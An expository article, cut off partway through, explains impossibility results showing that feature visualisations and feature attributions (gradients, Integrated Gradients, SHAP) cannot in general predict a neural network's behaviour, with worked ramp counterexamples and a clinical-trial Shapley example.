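# Impossibility results for predicting network behaviour from feature visualisation and attribution

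## Feature visualisation, feature attribution and what users expect to learn from them

Feature visualisation and feature attribution are two families of methods for explaining what an artificial neural network computes. A feature visualisation is an image synthesised to make one part of the network respond as strongly as possible. A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, that should show how much each feature contributed to the network's output on one example. Users usually want to learn how the network behaves on other inputs as well. They expect a part of the network whose visualisation looks like fur to respond to photographs of fur, and they expect the output to stay the same if a feature with a score of zero changes.

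Two sets of theorems show that neither expectation is guaranteed in general. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proves this for visualisations, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves it for a widely used class of attributions. Both are impossibility results, which prove that no method of a certain kind can do a certain job under explicit assumptions.

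### Networks, units and activations

A neural network is a function made up of many simple steps arranged in successive layers. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and outputs a probability for each class of object. Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers that govern each step, after which the function is fixed.

A unit is one neuron or one channel of the network. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and, very commonly, replaces a negative result with zero. A channel, the usual unit in image networks, applies one small filter at every position of the image, and visualisation methods usually average the results into one number. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Because each layer takes its input from the one before, the activation of a unit in any layer is a function u(x) of the original image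 x.

Each unit in the last layer of a classifier represents a class fixed before training. Training determines what the hidden units respond to, and researchers developed feature visualisation largely to find out what that is.

### Feature visualisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the procedure behind it, activation maximisation. They held the network's parameters fixed and looked for the image

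x_max = arg max u(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ,

where "arg max" means the input at which the function is highest and ‖x‖ = ρ fixes the overall magnitude of the image. Without some such limit, one could often raise the activation indefinitely just by scaling up the pixel values.

There are too many possible images to try them all, so the search starts from noise, with each pixel drawn at random between 0 and 1, and improves it step by step. Each step calculates the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, which is how fast the activation would rise if each pixel's value increased slightly. It then moves the image a small distance in that direction and rescales it to the average magnitude of the images in the dataset. The steps repeat until the activation hardly increases. A decade later, the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski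 and Clune, 2019) defined the task by the same arg max, but without the fixed magnitude.

Erhan and colleagues hoped that the pattern that most strongly activates a unit could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". They ran the search from nine random starting points on networks trained with 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images, and most runs ended at roughly the same pattern with roughly the same peak activation. They took this as a sign that each unit's response has a single dominant peak, and argued that displaying the peak characterises the unit well. But on 20 × 20 pixel patches the search no longer settled on a single best image, and they doubted that a simple picture could still describe a higher-layer unit as images grew larger.

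Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied the method to GoogLeNet, a network trained to classify photographs. On this network, plain uphill search produces images full of fine-grained noise, which activate the unit strongly but don't resemble anything in a photograph. Regularisation addresses this by adding penalties or constraints that push the search towards more natural images. Some regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes remain. A third approach trains a separate model of what real images look like and searches only among images that are plausible under that model. This produces the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the unit and which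 from the learned model. Olah and colleagues mostly relied on small transformations, together with a change of coordinates that damps fine-grained patterns. They ran 2,560 steps per image, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to five degrees and rescaling of up to five per cent.

Dataset photographs that excite a unit may not reveal which of their contents it responds to. If they show dogs on lawns, for example, either the dog or the grass could be what matters. Olah and colleagues argue that synthesising an image by optimisation can show "what a model is really looking for", because it separates the causes of a response from whatever merely accompanies them. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the announcement of the same work, went further and claimed that the technique makes visible what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects.

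The article itself was more careful. It warned that feature visualisation alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and that optimisation generally yields just one extreme example, which can mislead. The single strongest image for one unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. But when the optimisation was set to produce several different images, some had no eyes, indicating instead that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Geirhos and colleagues quote sceptics including Leavitt and Morcos, who in 2020 listed "that the visualization is representative of the neuron's behavior" among the potentially misleading assumptions that such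 methods encourage.

### Feature attribution

A visualisation describes one unit across all possible inputs, whereas an attribution describes a model's output at one input. Here f is the model, x is the example, and x₁ to xₚ are its features, such as a pixel in an image or the applicant's income in a credit model.

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay put:

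Gradientⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ, evaluated at x.

Bilodeau and colleagues trace the use of gradients for feature attribution to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). The gradient describes the network's behaviour only very close to the input x. If the output has levelled off, as happens when a classifier is nearly certain, the gradient can be close to zero even for the features that brought the output to that level.

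Many later methods therefore compare the example with a baseline. This is a reference input meant to represent the absence of information, such as an all-black image or a row of zeros, or else a whole distribution of inputs, often the training data. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, follows the straight line from a baseline b to the example x and accumulates the gradient along the way:

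IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the example. If the baseline is a distribution, one averages the result over baselines drawn from it.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee also published in 2017, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it jointly. The players are now the features. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the average output when the features in S take their values from the example and the rest take theirs from the baseline. The score of feature j is a weighted average of what j adds to each set S that does not already contain it:

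SHAPⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ].

With these weights, the score for feature j is the average change in the model's output when j switches from its baseline value to its value in the example, taken over every possible order of switching the features one at a time. This is the marginal version of SHAP, which Bilodeau and colleagues analyse because the most common implementation uses it.

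The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ illustrates the differences. The baseline is (0, 0), and the example is (2, 3), where the output is 2² × 3 = 12.

- Gradient: the derivative for x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 12, and for x₂ it is x₁² = 4.
- Integrated Gradients: on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3) the point is (2α, 3α). The score of x₁ is 2 × ∫ 2(2α)(3α) dα = 2 × 4 = 8, and the score of x₂ is 3 × ∫ (2α)² dα = 3 × 4/3 = 4.
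- SHAP: switching x₁ first changes the output from 0 to f(2, 0) = 0, so it adds nothing; switching it second changes the output from f(0, 3) = 0 to 12. The average is 6. The same calculation gives 6 for x₂.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of method. If the baseline is (2, 0), x₁ has the same value in the baseline and the example, so both baseline methods give it a score of zero.

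| Method | Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 12 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | 8 | 4 |
| SHAP | (0, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, 0) | 0 | 12 |
| SHAP | (2, 0) | 0 | 12 |

In the last four rows the scores add up to 12, the difference between the output at the example and at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and the attribution theorem relies on it and on linearity. All these numbers are correct by their own definitions, but a user may want to know something else, such as what happens if x₁ rises from 2 to 3. The output then increases by 15, from 12 to 27. A user who extrapolated from the gradient would expect an increase of 12, and one who took the zeros in the last two rows to mean that x₁ has no effect would expect no change.

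### Reading behaviour off scores: a study of cancer trials

Researchers do read scores this way when the answer matters. *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (Liu, Rizzo and colleagues, 2021), a study from Stanford University, the company Genentech and elsewhere, examined the rules that decide which patients may enter a cancer trial. The researchers' tool, Trial Pathfinder, used health records to emulate completed trials of treatments for non-small cell lung cancer under different sets of rules. The outcome was the hazard ratio for overall survival, which is roughly the death rate among treated patients divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a lower figure favours the treatment. The Shapley value of a criterion here is the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that criterion, taken over combinations of the others, as *The role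 of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains.

Bilodeau and colleagues are concerned by Liu and colleagues' conclusion that criteria with Shapley values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival". *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that some common criteria, such as laboratory results, barely affected the measured benefit, and that using the data to relax the criteria doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. A later review, *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, presents the tool as a way to relax criteria without sacrificing patient safety.

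A near-zero Shapley value does not show that a feature has no effect, because the value is an average, and an average can be zero when its parts are not. In an invented example, a trial with two possible criteria, A and B, has a hazard ratio of 0.80 with neither, 0.70 with A alone, 0.80 with B alone and 0.90 with both. Adding A lowers the ratio by 0.10 if B is absent and raises it by 0.10 if B is present, so A's Shapley value is exactly zero even though the choice to use A matters in both cases.

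None of this shows that Liu and colleagues were wrong about any actual criterion. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, a later trial-emulation study, cites what appears to be their work as finding that hazard ratios varied little across combinations of criteria. If they did vary little, that supports the conclusion directly, and better than the averages do. The theorem that this case motivates also does not quite cover it. A criterion is either applied or not, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues assume continuous features and expect their proof to extend to discrete features only if these take more than a few values.

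### When an explanation answers a question

The theorems about visualisations and those about attributions have the same form. An explanation method takes a function and returns a summary of it, the explanation, and many functions have the same explanation. Suppose a user knows beforehand only that the function belongs to a certain set, the function class, and wants to answer a question about it. The explanation settles the question if the answer is the same for every function in the class that has that explanation. Otherwise, the user cannot work out the answer from the explanation, however skilled they are at reading it, because functions with different answers have the same explanation.

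Suppose two units each take a single number between 0 and 1 as input. The first has activation u(x) = 4x(1 − x), a broad hump. The second has activation v(x) = 1 − 10|x − 0.5| where that is positive and 0 elsewhere, a narrow spike. Both reach their maximum of 1 at x = 0.5, so activation maximisation returns the same input for both. At x = 0.3, the hump has an activation of 0.84 and the spike has 0. The hump stays above half its maximum over about 71 per cent of the range, the spike over 10 per cent. Knowing the peak is enough to settle some questions, such as whether the activation ever exceeds 0.9, but not to predict the activation at 0.3. Knowing that the activation has a single peak, as Erhan and colleagues believed of the units in their small networks, would not help, because both curves have only one.

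Prior knowledge can supply the missing information. If the user already knows that the curve is a parabola and that it is zero at x = 0, the position and height of the peak determine the whole curve, including every other activation. What a user can learn from an explanation therefore depends on the function class as well as on the explanation.

The same reasoning applies to scores. With the baseline (2, 0), the function x₁²x₂ received scores of 0 for x₁ and 12 for x₂ at the example (2, 3). Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give the same two scores to the function 4x₂, which does not depend on x₁. A user who sees a zero for x₁ therefore cannot tell whether the model ignores x₁ or whether a small change to x₁ has a large effect. This pair is easy to find because the baseline has the same x₁ value as the example. Bilodeau and colleagues construct such pairs for baselines that differ from the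 example in that feature.

Explanations inevitably lose information, because one picture, or one score per feature, cannot record everything about a function with millions of parameters. A summary can discard nearly everything and still serve its purpose. The average of ten numbers, for example, determines their sum but not how far apart they lie. In two impossibility results, however, the lost information includes the answer to the user's question. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that some pair of different models will always share an attribution, but they prove something stronger. For any two ways in which the output might respond to a feature near the example, a sufficiently rich function class contains a model of each kind with identical scores. Geirhos and colleagues prove a counterpart for visualisations, in which units that share a visualisation differ in the activations that the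 user hoped to predict.

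## Why a unit's strongest inputs do not determine its other responses

To prove this, Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit purely as a function and its visualisation as a few facts about that function. They then work out how accurately someone with only those facts could predict the rest. The location of a function's maximum alone does not determine its other values, as the hump and the spike with the same peak showed. A user of feature visualisation can get around this by asking for less precise predictions or by bringing in knowledge about the network, and the theorems cover both cases.

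### What the user receives and what they must predict

An image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528. The set of all such lists is [0, 1]^d, and a unit is a function f from this set to [0, 1]. Class probabilities already lie in that range, and one can rescale the activations of any other bounded unit to fit it.

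The visualisation of f consists of four items:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max).

Here x_min and x_max are the images with the lowest and highest activations, and f_min and f_max are those activations. The theorems assume that the search has found these true extremes and that the user knows the exact activations there, so a poor search cannot explain the failures that follow. In practice users get less than this. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that activation maximisation is generally a non-convex problem, which may have many separate peaks, and that gradient ascent looks only for a local maximum, an image with a higher activation than its close neighbours but perhaps not the highest of all.

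A decoder D is any rule that turns these four items into a predicted activation for every possible image. It could be a formula, another neural network, or a person who looks at the two images and predicts the activation. The theorems place no limit on the decoder's skill or computing power. They require only that it make the same prediction for two units with the same visualisation.

Geirhos and colleagues measure understanding by prediction because the literature makes broad claims for feature visualisation. It promises insight into what a unit detects in general, not into its response to a handful of images. They consider three tasks, from the most to the least demanding:

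- Exact prediction: state f(x) for any new image x.
- Approximate prediction: state f(x) to within a small error ε.
- Nearer the maximum or the minimum: state only whether f(x) lies above or below the midpoint m = (f_min + f_max)/2.

They score a prediction g by its largest error over all images, which mathematicians call the sup norm:

‖f − g‖∞ = the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over all x.

One badly predicted image is enough to make this number large. No theorem could show the stronger result that prediction fails at every image. A continuous unit takes every value between f_min and f_max, so even a constant guess within that range is exactly right for some image.

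### The midpoint guess as a standard of comparison

Some accuracy comes free with the two activations f_min and f_max. Proposition 1 in the paper concerns a decoder that ignores both images and predicts the midpoint m everywhere. Since f(x) is never above f_max or below f_min,

f(x) − m ≤ f_max − m = (f_max − f_min)/2, and

m − f(x) ≤ m − f_min = (f_max − f_min)/2.

The error is therefore at most half the range of activations. If a unit's activations run from 0.1 to 0.9, a guess of 0.5 is off by at most 0.4. The images x_min and x_max help with prediction, in the sense of the theorems, only if some decoder can use them to guarantee an error smaller than half the range.

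### Two units with one visualisation

A short lemma reduces the whole problem to finding a suitable pair of functions. Suppose that f₁ and f₂ have the same visualisation. Any decoder then makes the same prediction g for both. At every image x, the gap between the two functions is no greater than the sum of the two errors:

|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f₁(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − f₂(x)|.

At least one of the two errors is therefore at least half the gap, so at the image where the gap is largest, the decoder errs by at least half of ‖f₁ − f₂‖∞ on one of the two units. If two units shared a visualisation but differed by the full range of activations, no decoder could guarantee a smaller worst-case error than guessing the midpoint of that range.

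Geirhos and colleagues construct such a pair for inputs with a single dimension. Let x_min = 0.2 and x_max = 0.8, with activations of 0 and 1. One function, the late ramp, stays at 0 until halfway between the extremes and then climbs:

f₁(x) = 0 up to x = 0.5, then (10x − 5)/3 up to x = 0.8, then 1.

The other, the early ramp, climbs at once and has already levelled off by the halfway point:

f₂(x) = 0 up to x = 0.2, then (10x − 2)/3 up to x = 0.5, then 1.

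| Input x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late ramp f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Early ramp f₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both ramps have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0.2 and their highest value, 1, at x = 0.8. At x = 0.5, the late ramp is still 0 and the early ramp is already 1. A decoder that predicts p there errs by p on the late ramp and by 1 − p on the early ramp. The larger error is smallest at the midpoint guess, p = 0.5.

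The same construction works for any visualisation. The late ramp stays at f_min until halfway between x_min and x_max, where the early ramp reaches f_max, so the two differ there by the full range. If x_max lies to the left of x_min, both ramps fall instead of rising. For images, both ramps can depend on a single coordinate in which x_min and x_max differ. The two units then respond only to one colour value of one pixel, and they differ by the full range on every image where that value is halfway between those in x_min and x_max, whatever the rest of the image shows.

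Theorem 1 follows from the lemma and this pair. For every decoder D and every function f in the class, there is a function f′ in the same class with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2.

This rules out a guarantee of exact prediction for any unit that is not constant, and of prediction to within any ε smaller than half the unit's range. Guessing the midpoint of the range already guarantees an error of at most half the range without using the images, so knowing which inputs produce the extremes does not improve the guarantee.

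Theorem 2 shows that the least demanding task fails as well. At x = 0.5 the late ramp is below the midpoint and the early ramp is above it. A decoder has to give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. In the notation of the paper, where 1[A] equals 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false,

‖1[f′ > m] − 1[D(Φ(f′)) > m]‖∞ ≥ 1,

unless f is constant. Choosing at random would not help either. If a user answers "above the midpoint" with probability q, they are wrong with probability q on the late ramp and 1 − q on the early ramp. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so no strategy can guarantee better odds than a coin toss at this input.

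### Why common assumptions do not exclude the pair

Knowledge about the unit improves the guarantee only if it excludes one of the two ramps. If the unit is a black box, the user knows nothing about it, so both ramps remain possible. Knowing that the unit is piecewise affine, meaning that its function consists of straight pieces, excludes neither ramp, since both have this form. Knowing that the unit is monotone, meaning that its activation either never falls or never rises as the inputs rise, doesn't help either, because neither ramp ever falls.

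Neural networks built from ReLUs, the neurons that replace a negative result with zero, can compute both ramps exactly:

f₁(x) = (10/3) × max(0, x − 0.5) − (10/3) × max(0, x − 0.8),

f₂(x) = (10/3) × max(0, x − 0.2) − (10/3) × max(0, x − 0.5).

Each formula describes a network in which an output neuron combines the outputs of two hidden neurons. The two networks have the same weights and differ only in the constants inside the brackets.

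For more complicated functions, the proof relies on a general result. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved that every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function and that every such function can be computed by some ReLU network. A function of n inputs needs at most log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, which is 18 layers for the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour photograph. They also proved that a function of a single input with p pieces needs at least p − 1 and at most p neurons in one hidden layer. The ramps have three pieces and two neurons each, so they are about as simple as functions of their kind can be.

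With more than one input, the result limits the network's depth but gives no tight limit on its size, so Theorem 1 covers networks of any size. A user who knows the exact architecture starts from a smaller function class. The proof does not treat this case separately, though it would be hard to rule out such a simple pair by size alone.

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the correct labels. To examine whether this narrows the possibilities further, Geirhos and colleagues represent the ideal outcome of training by a class of networks that achieve the lowest possible expected loss on some distribution of inputs and labels. They allow any loss in the Bregman family, which includes squared error. Banerjee, Guo and Wang showed in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* that the best prediction under every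 loss in this family is the average label for the given input.

Either ramp can be the ideal result of training, depending on the data. If x is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and labelled 1 with probability f₁(x) and 0 otherwise, the average label at x is f₁(x), so a perfectly trained network computes the late ramp. Here, inputs at 0.65 are labelled 1 half the time, and inputs at 0.5 are always labelled 0. If the labels follow f₂ instead, inputs at 0.5 are always labelled 1, and perfect training produces the early ramp.

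A user who knows that training succeeded, but not what the data were, therefore cannot rule out either function. The proof uses data constructed for the purpose, so it does not show how often training on real photographs produces units that share a visualisation but differ this much. Some stronger assumptions constrain the two functions, notably that they are convex, that they are affine, or that there is a known limit on how steeply the activation can change.

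### What it means to answer "No"

Geirhos and colleagues summarise their results in a table with a row for each function class and a column for each of the three tasks. Most entries are "No", which could stand for any of several claims, some stronger than others.

The weakest impossibility claim would be that at least one unit has a visualisation that misleads its user. One contrived example would prove this, and the result would be of little interest. The strongest claim would be that visualisations never lead to a correct prediction for any unit. This cannot be true, because for any given f, some decoder returns f when it receives Φ(f). For example, a decoder that always predicts the early ramp is correct for every unit that is an early ramp.

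The theorems prove that for every decoder and every unit f, apart from corner cases such as constant functions, there is a unit f′ in the same class that has the same visualisation but that the decoder predicts badly. For example, a decoder that draws a straight line from the minimum to the maximum is exactly right if the unit rises evenly, but it is wrong by 0.5 at the halfway point for both the early ramp and the late ramp. A decoder that always predicts the early ramp has an error of 1 if the unit is a late ramp.

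Some users will therefore make correct predictions, but they cannot tell from the visualisation that they are right, because it would look the same if they were wrong. They might be able to tell with additional information, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether the training data or the training procedure could provide it.

The proof establishes slightly more than the theorem states. The theorem allows f′ to depend on the decoder, but the proof uses the same two ramps as counterexamples for every decoder that receives a given visualisation, and only the choice between them depends on the decoder. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation gives reliable understanding of only an extremely small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general.

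### Tied extremes and the wrong norm

The published proof has a small gap. The late ramp's activation is 0 everywhere from x = 0 to 0.5, including at x = 0.2, so it has no single lowest point and the visualisation needs a rule for choosing among the tied inputs. If the rule is to choose the leftmost, the visualisation shows extremes at 0 and 0.8 for the late ramp and at 0 and 0.5 for the early ramp, so a user could tell the ramps apart.

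Tilting the flat stretches slightly solves the problem. One way to do this is to blend a small share ε of the original unit f into each ramp:

(1 − ε)f₁ + εf and (1 − ε)f₂ + εf.

Suppose that f has its only minimum at 0.2 and its only maximum at 0.8, with activations of 0 and 1. All three functions agree at those two inputs, so the blends also have activations of 0 and 1 there. At every other input f lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the blends do too. Both blends therefore have their only minimum and maximum at the same inputs as f, yet they differ by 1 − ε at 0.5.

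For instance, let f run in straight lines from 0.5 at x = 0 down to 0 at x = 0.2, up to 1 at x = 0.8 and down to 0.5 at x = 1. With ε = 0.02, the blended late ramp has an activation of 0.01 at x = 0.5 and the blended early ramp has 0.99. Every decoder errs by at least 0.49 on one of them, compared with 0.5 before. Shrinking ε brings the bound in Theorem 1 as close to half the range as desired. Theorem 2 is unaffected because 0.01 and 0.99 still lie on opposite sides of the midpoint.

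The blends also stay within the function class. Blending two piecewise affine functions gives another piecewise affine function, and a network can compute a blend by running both parts side by side. A monotone function of one input can have unique extremes only at the two ends of its input range, so for monotone units the ramps run from 0 to 1 instead of from 0.2 to 0.8. Since all three functions rise, the blends rise too. The argument also holds when f has ties, as a ReLU neuron may when it outputs zero for a large share of inputs. The blends can be tied only where f is, so a rule that takes the first tied input in some fixed order still selects the same input.

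The other problem is that Geirhos and colleagues, in the main text of the conference version, state the inequality in Theorem 2 with an L2 norm (the square root of the average squared error over all inputs) instead of the sup norm. Read literally, this would mean that a user misjudges practically every input, which is false for monotone units. If the extremes are at 0.2 and 0.8, a rising unit crosses its midpoint somewhere between them. A user who answers "below" for inputs up to 0.5 and "above" for the rest is wrong only between the crossing and 0.5, which is at most 0.3 of the range. The L2 norm of the error is then at most √0.3, or about 0.55, and not 1. The theorem holds with the sup norm, which the proof in the appendix uses and for which a single wrong answer is enough.

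### From all inputs to natural inputs

Both theorems guarantee that the decoder fails at some input, but not that anyone would use that input. Most points in [0, 1]^d look like static, whereas users of an image classifier care about photographs. They could accept knowing nothing about how a unit responds to static if visualisations told them how it responds to natural inputs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a visualisation method as unreliable if two units exist that have the same visualisation but behave differently on the relevant test data.

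Visualisations generally don't look like photographs. In the example Geirhos and colleagues show, the image does not resemble one at any stage of the search. If visualisations did resemble natural images, they would be a better guide to a unit's responses to those images, because a continuous function cannot change abruptly between similar inputs.

If the two kinds of image are separate, the visualisation places almost no constraint on the responses to photographs. Let V be the set of visualisations and N the set of natural images, and suppose that both sets include their boundaries and have no image in common. Write dist(x, V) for the distance from x to the nearest image in V, and likewise for N. The function

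s(x) = dist(x, V) / (dist(x, V) + dist(x, N))

is 0 on V, 1 on N, and changes continuously in between. Now take any two continuous functions g and h, and combine them:

u(x) = (1 − s(x)) × g(x) + s(x) × h(x).

This combined unit u is continuous, equals g on the visualisations and equals h on the natural images. One can therefore choose its responses to natural images without changing its responses to the visualisations, as long as h stays between the lowest and highest values of g. Otherwise some natural image would replace a visualisation as the strongest or weakest input. This restriction is mild, because visualisations usually produce much higher activations than natural images.

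A small example shows how badly predictions can fail under these conditions. Suppose natural inputs lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and two units both have their minimum of 0 at 0.05 and their maximum of 1 at 0.95. Each unit's response is linear between the values in this table.

| Input x | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising on natural inputs | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
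| Falling on natural inputs | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 |

The extremes are unique, so both units have the same visualisation. The rising unit has an activation of 0.35 at x = 0.4 and 0.65 at x = 0.6, while the falling unit has these activations the other way round. The same reversal occurs for any two natural inputs, so someone who used the visualisation to predict which of the two excites the unit more would be right about one unit and wrong about the other. By contrast, the two ramps contradict each other completely only at the halfway point. But a user who knew that the activation never falls between the two extremes could exclude the falling unit. A limit on steepness might exclude it too, because it climbs steeply in both gaps between the visualisations and the natural inputs.

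Geirhos and colleagues prove a version of this argument for neural networks. Their result covers any search procedure that starts from random images. They assume that natural images and all the images the search passes through have disjoint support, which means roughly that no region of image space contains both. Under this assumption, for any two bounded units there is a network whose activations match one unit on the search images and the other on natural images, with probability one in each case.

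Theorems 1 and 2 concern the exact arg max, but the images that regularised methods find may not be the true extremes. This lemma allows any search procedure, so it applies to regularised methods too, provided that their images remain separate from natural ones. It also covers the intermediate images, so a user would not learn more by watching the search.

Most searches follow gradients, so the network must match the visualised unit throughout a small neighbourhood of each image. The lemma does not include this requirement, but the argument can accommodate it, because two disjoint closed sets of images in [0, 1]^d are always a positive distance apart, which leaves room for such neighbourhoods.

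Whether visualisations and natural inputs are separate is an empirical question. Geirhos and colleagues consider it plausible that they are, because they altered real networks so that the visualisations changed while the responses to photographs stayed almost the same. The assumption that they are separate is less secure for methods that search only among realistic images. If a visualisation were identical to a photograph, its activation would be the unit's response to that photograph and, by continuity, would constrain the response to very similar ones. The responses to most other photographs would still be unconstrained.

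### Showing the most activating photographs instead

Researchers often show the photographs in a dataset that activate a unit most strongly, alongside synthesised images or in place of them. These photographs are natural inputs, so the argument from separation does not apply. But Geirhos and colleagues expect their theorems to extend to such examples, as long as the examples do not narrow down the function class too much. Their argument, which is brief and not a full proof, is that two simple piecewise linear functions can have the same five or ten local maxima and still behave very differently, even quite close to those maxima.

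In the earlier example of dogs photographed on lawns, a unit that responds to dogs and a unit that responds to grass can have all the same top examples but respond differently to a dog on a beach.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 photographs, activations lie between 0 and 1, and the user sees the nine photographs that activate a unit most strongly, along with their activations, the lowest of which is 0.90. The user can infer only that the activations for the other 991 are no higher than 0.90. Two units could match on the nine photographs while one has an activation of 0 on all the others and the other has 0.89. By the two-function lemma, any prediction for one of these other photographs is wrong by at least 0.445 for one of the two units. This is hardly better than guessing the midpoint, 0.5, without seeing any photographs, which guarantees an error of at most 0.5.

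If the weakest photograph on the list has activation v and the lowest possible activation is f_min, the best guaranteed error for an unseen photograph in the dataset is (v − f_min)/2. A longer list reduces this error by lowering v. For example, if the lowest possible activation is 0 and the weakest of the strongest 500 photographs has an activation of 0.30, a user who saw those 500 could predict each of the others to within 0.15. The upper limit v does not apply to photographs outside the dataset, because a new photograph may activate the unit more strongly than any on the list.

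## Assumptions under which a visualisation predicts responses

Geirhos and colleagues examine four assumptions about the unit: that it is convex, that its steepness has a known limit, that it is affine, and that it is constant. Each can rule out the late ramp, the early ramp or both. Exact recovery of every activation is guaranteed only if the unit is constant, or affine with a single input. The other assumptions narrow the possibilities to varying degrees, but the published bounds overstate how much convexity helps and understate how much a limit on steepness helps.

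### Convex units

A unit is convex if its activation at any point on the straight line between two images is never above the value that one gets by interpolating between the activations at the two ends:

f(αx + (1 − α)x′) ≤ αf(x) + (1 − α)f(x′), for every α between 0 and 1.

A convex unit with one input has its maximum at an end of the input range. If the unit has many inputs, the maximum is at a corner of [0, 1]^d, so every colour value in the visualisation is either 0 or 1.

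Suppose the minimum is 0 at x = 0 and the maximum is 1 at x = 1. If f is convex, it cannot rise above the straight line between these points, so f(x) is at most x. The unit can still stay flat for a while and climb late, as the two bent functions in this table do.

| Input x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Flat until 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
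| Flat until 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The proof of Theorem 3 compares the straight line with the function that is flat until halfway. They differ by 0.5 at x = 0.5, so by the two-function lemma every decoder errs by at least 0.25 on one of them. In general, the theorem shows that the worst error is at least a quarter of the range, compared with half in Theorem 1. Geirhos and colleagues say only that convexity might "possibly" allow this improvement, and in fact it does not. The straight line and the function that is flat until 0.9 differ by 0.9, which forces an error of at least 0.45. Moving the bend closer to 1 brings the forced error as close to a half as desired. (The flat stretches create ties for the minimum, which a slight tilt removes, as it did for the ramps.)

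Convexity does help at some inputs. In this example the activation at x lies between 0 and x, so a user who predicts x/2 is off by at most x/2, which is 0.05 at x = 0.1. The user can also be sure that the activation is below the midpoint for every input below 0.5. At x = 0.75, however, the activation could be 0 or 0.75, so the user can't tell which side of the midpoint it is on, and Theorem 2 therefore covers convex units too.

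A user needs to know much more to recover a convex network completely. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) studies the recovery of every weight in networks that are convex in their input. It assumes that all neurons raise their input to the same fixed power and have no bias terms, and that the learner knows the architecture and can obtain the network's output for any input.

### A known limit on steepness

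A unit is L-Lipschitz if its activation changes by at most L times the change in its input. Geirhos and colleagues measure the change in an image as the largest change in any single colour value. If the user knows L, the images that give the unit's minimum and maximum activations also limit its activations on nearby images, because a small change in the image can raise the minimum or lower the maximum only by a limited amount.

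The extremes of the two ramps are again 0 at x = 0.2 and 1 at x = 0.8. The activation at x is at most L|x − 0.2| and at least 1 − L|x − 0.8|, and it must stay between 0 and 1. These limits give the following possible activations.

| Input x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 4 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 | 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| L = 2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 to 1 |

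With L = 4, the activation at 0.5 could be anything from 0 to 1, so the user can guarantee nothing better than the midpoint guess. Theorem 4 states the condition for this: the worst error is at least half the range whenever

2(f_max − f_min) ≤ L|x_max − x_min|.

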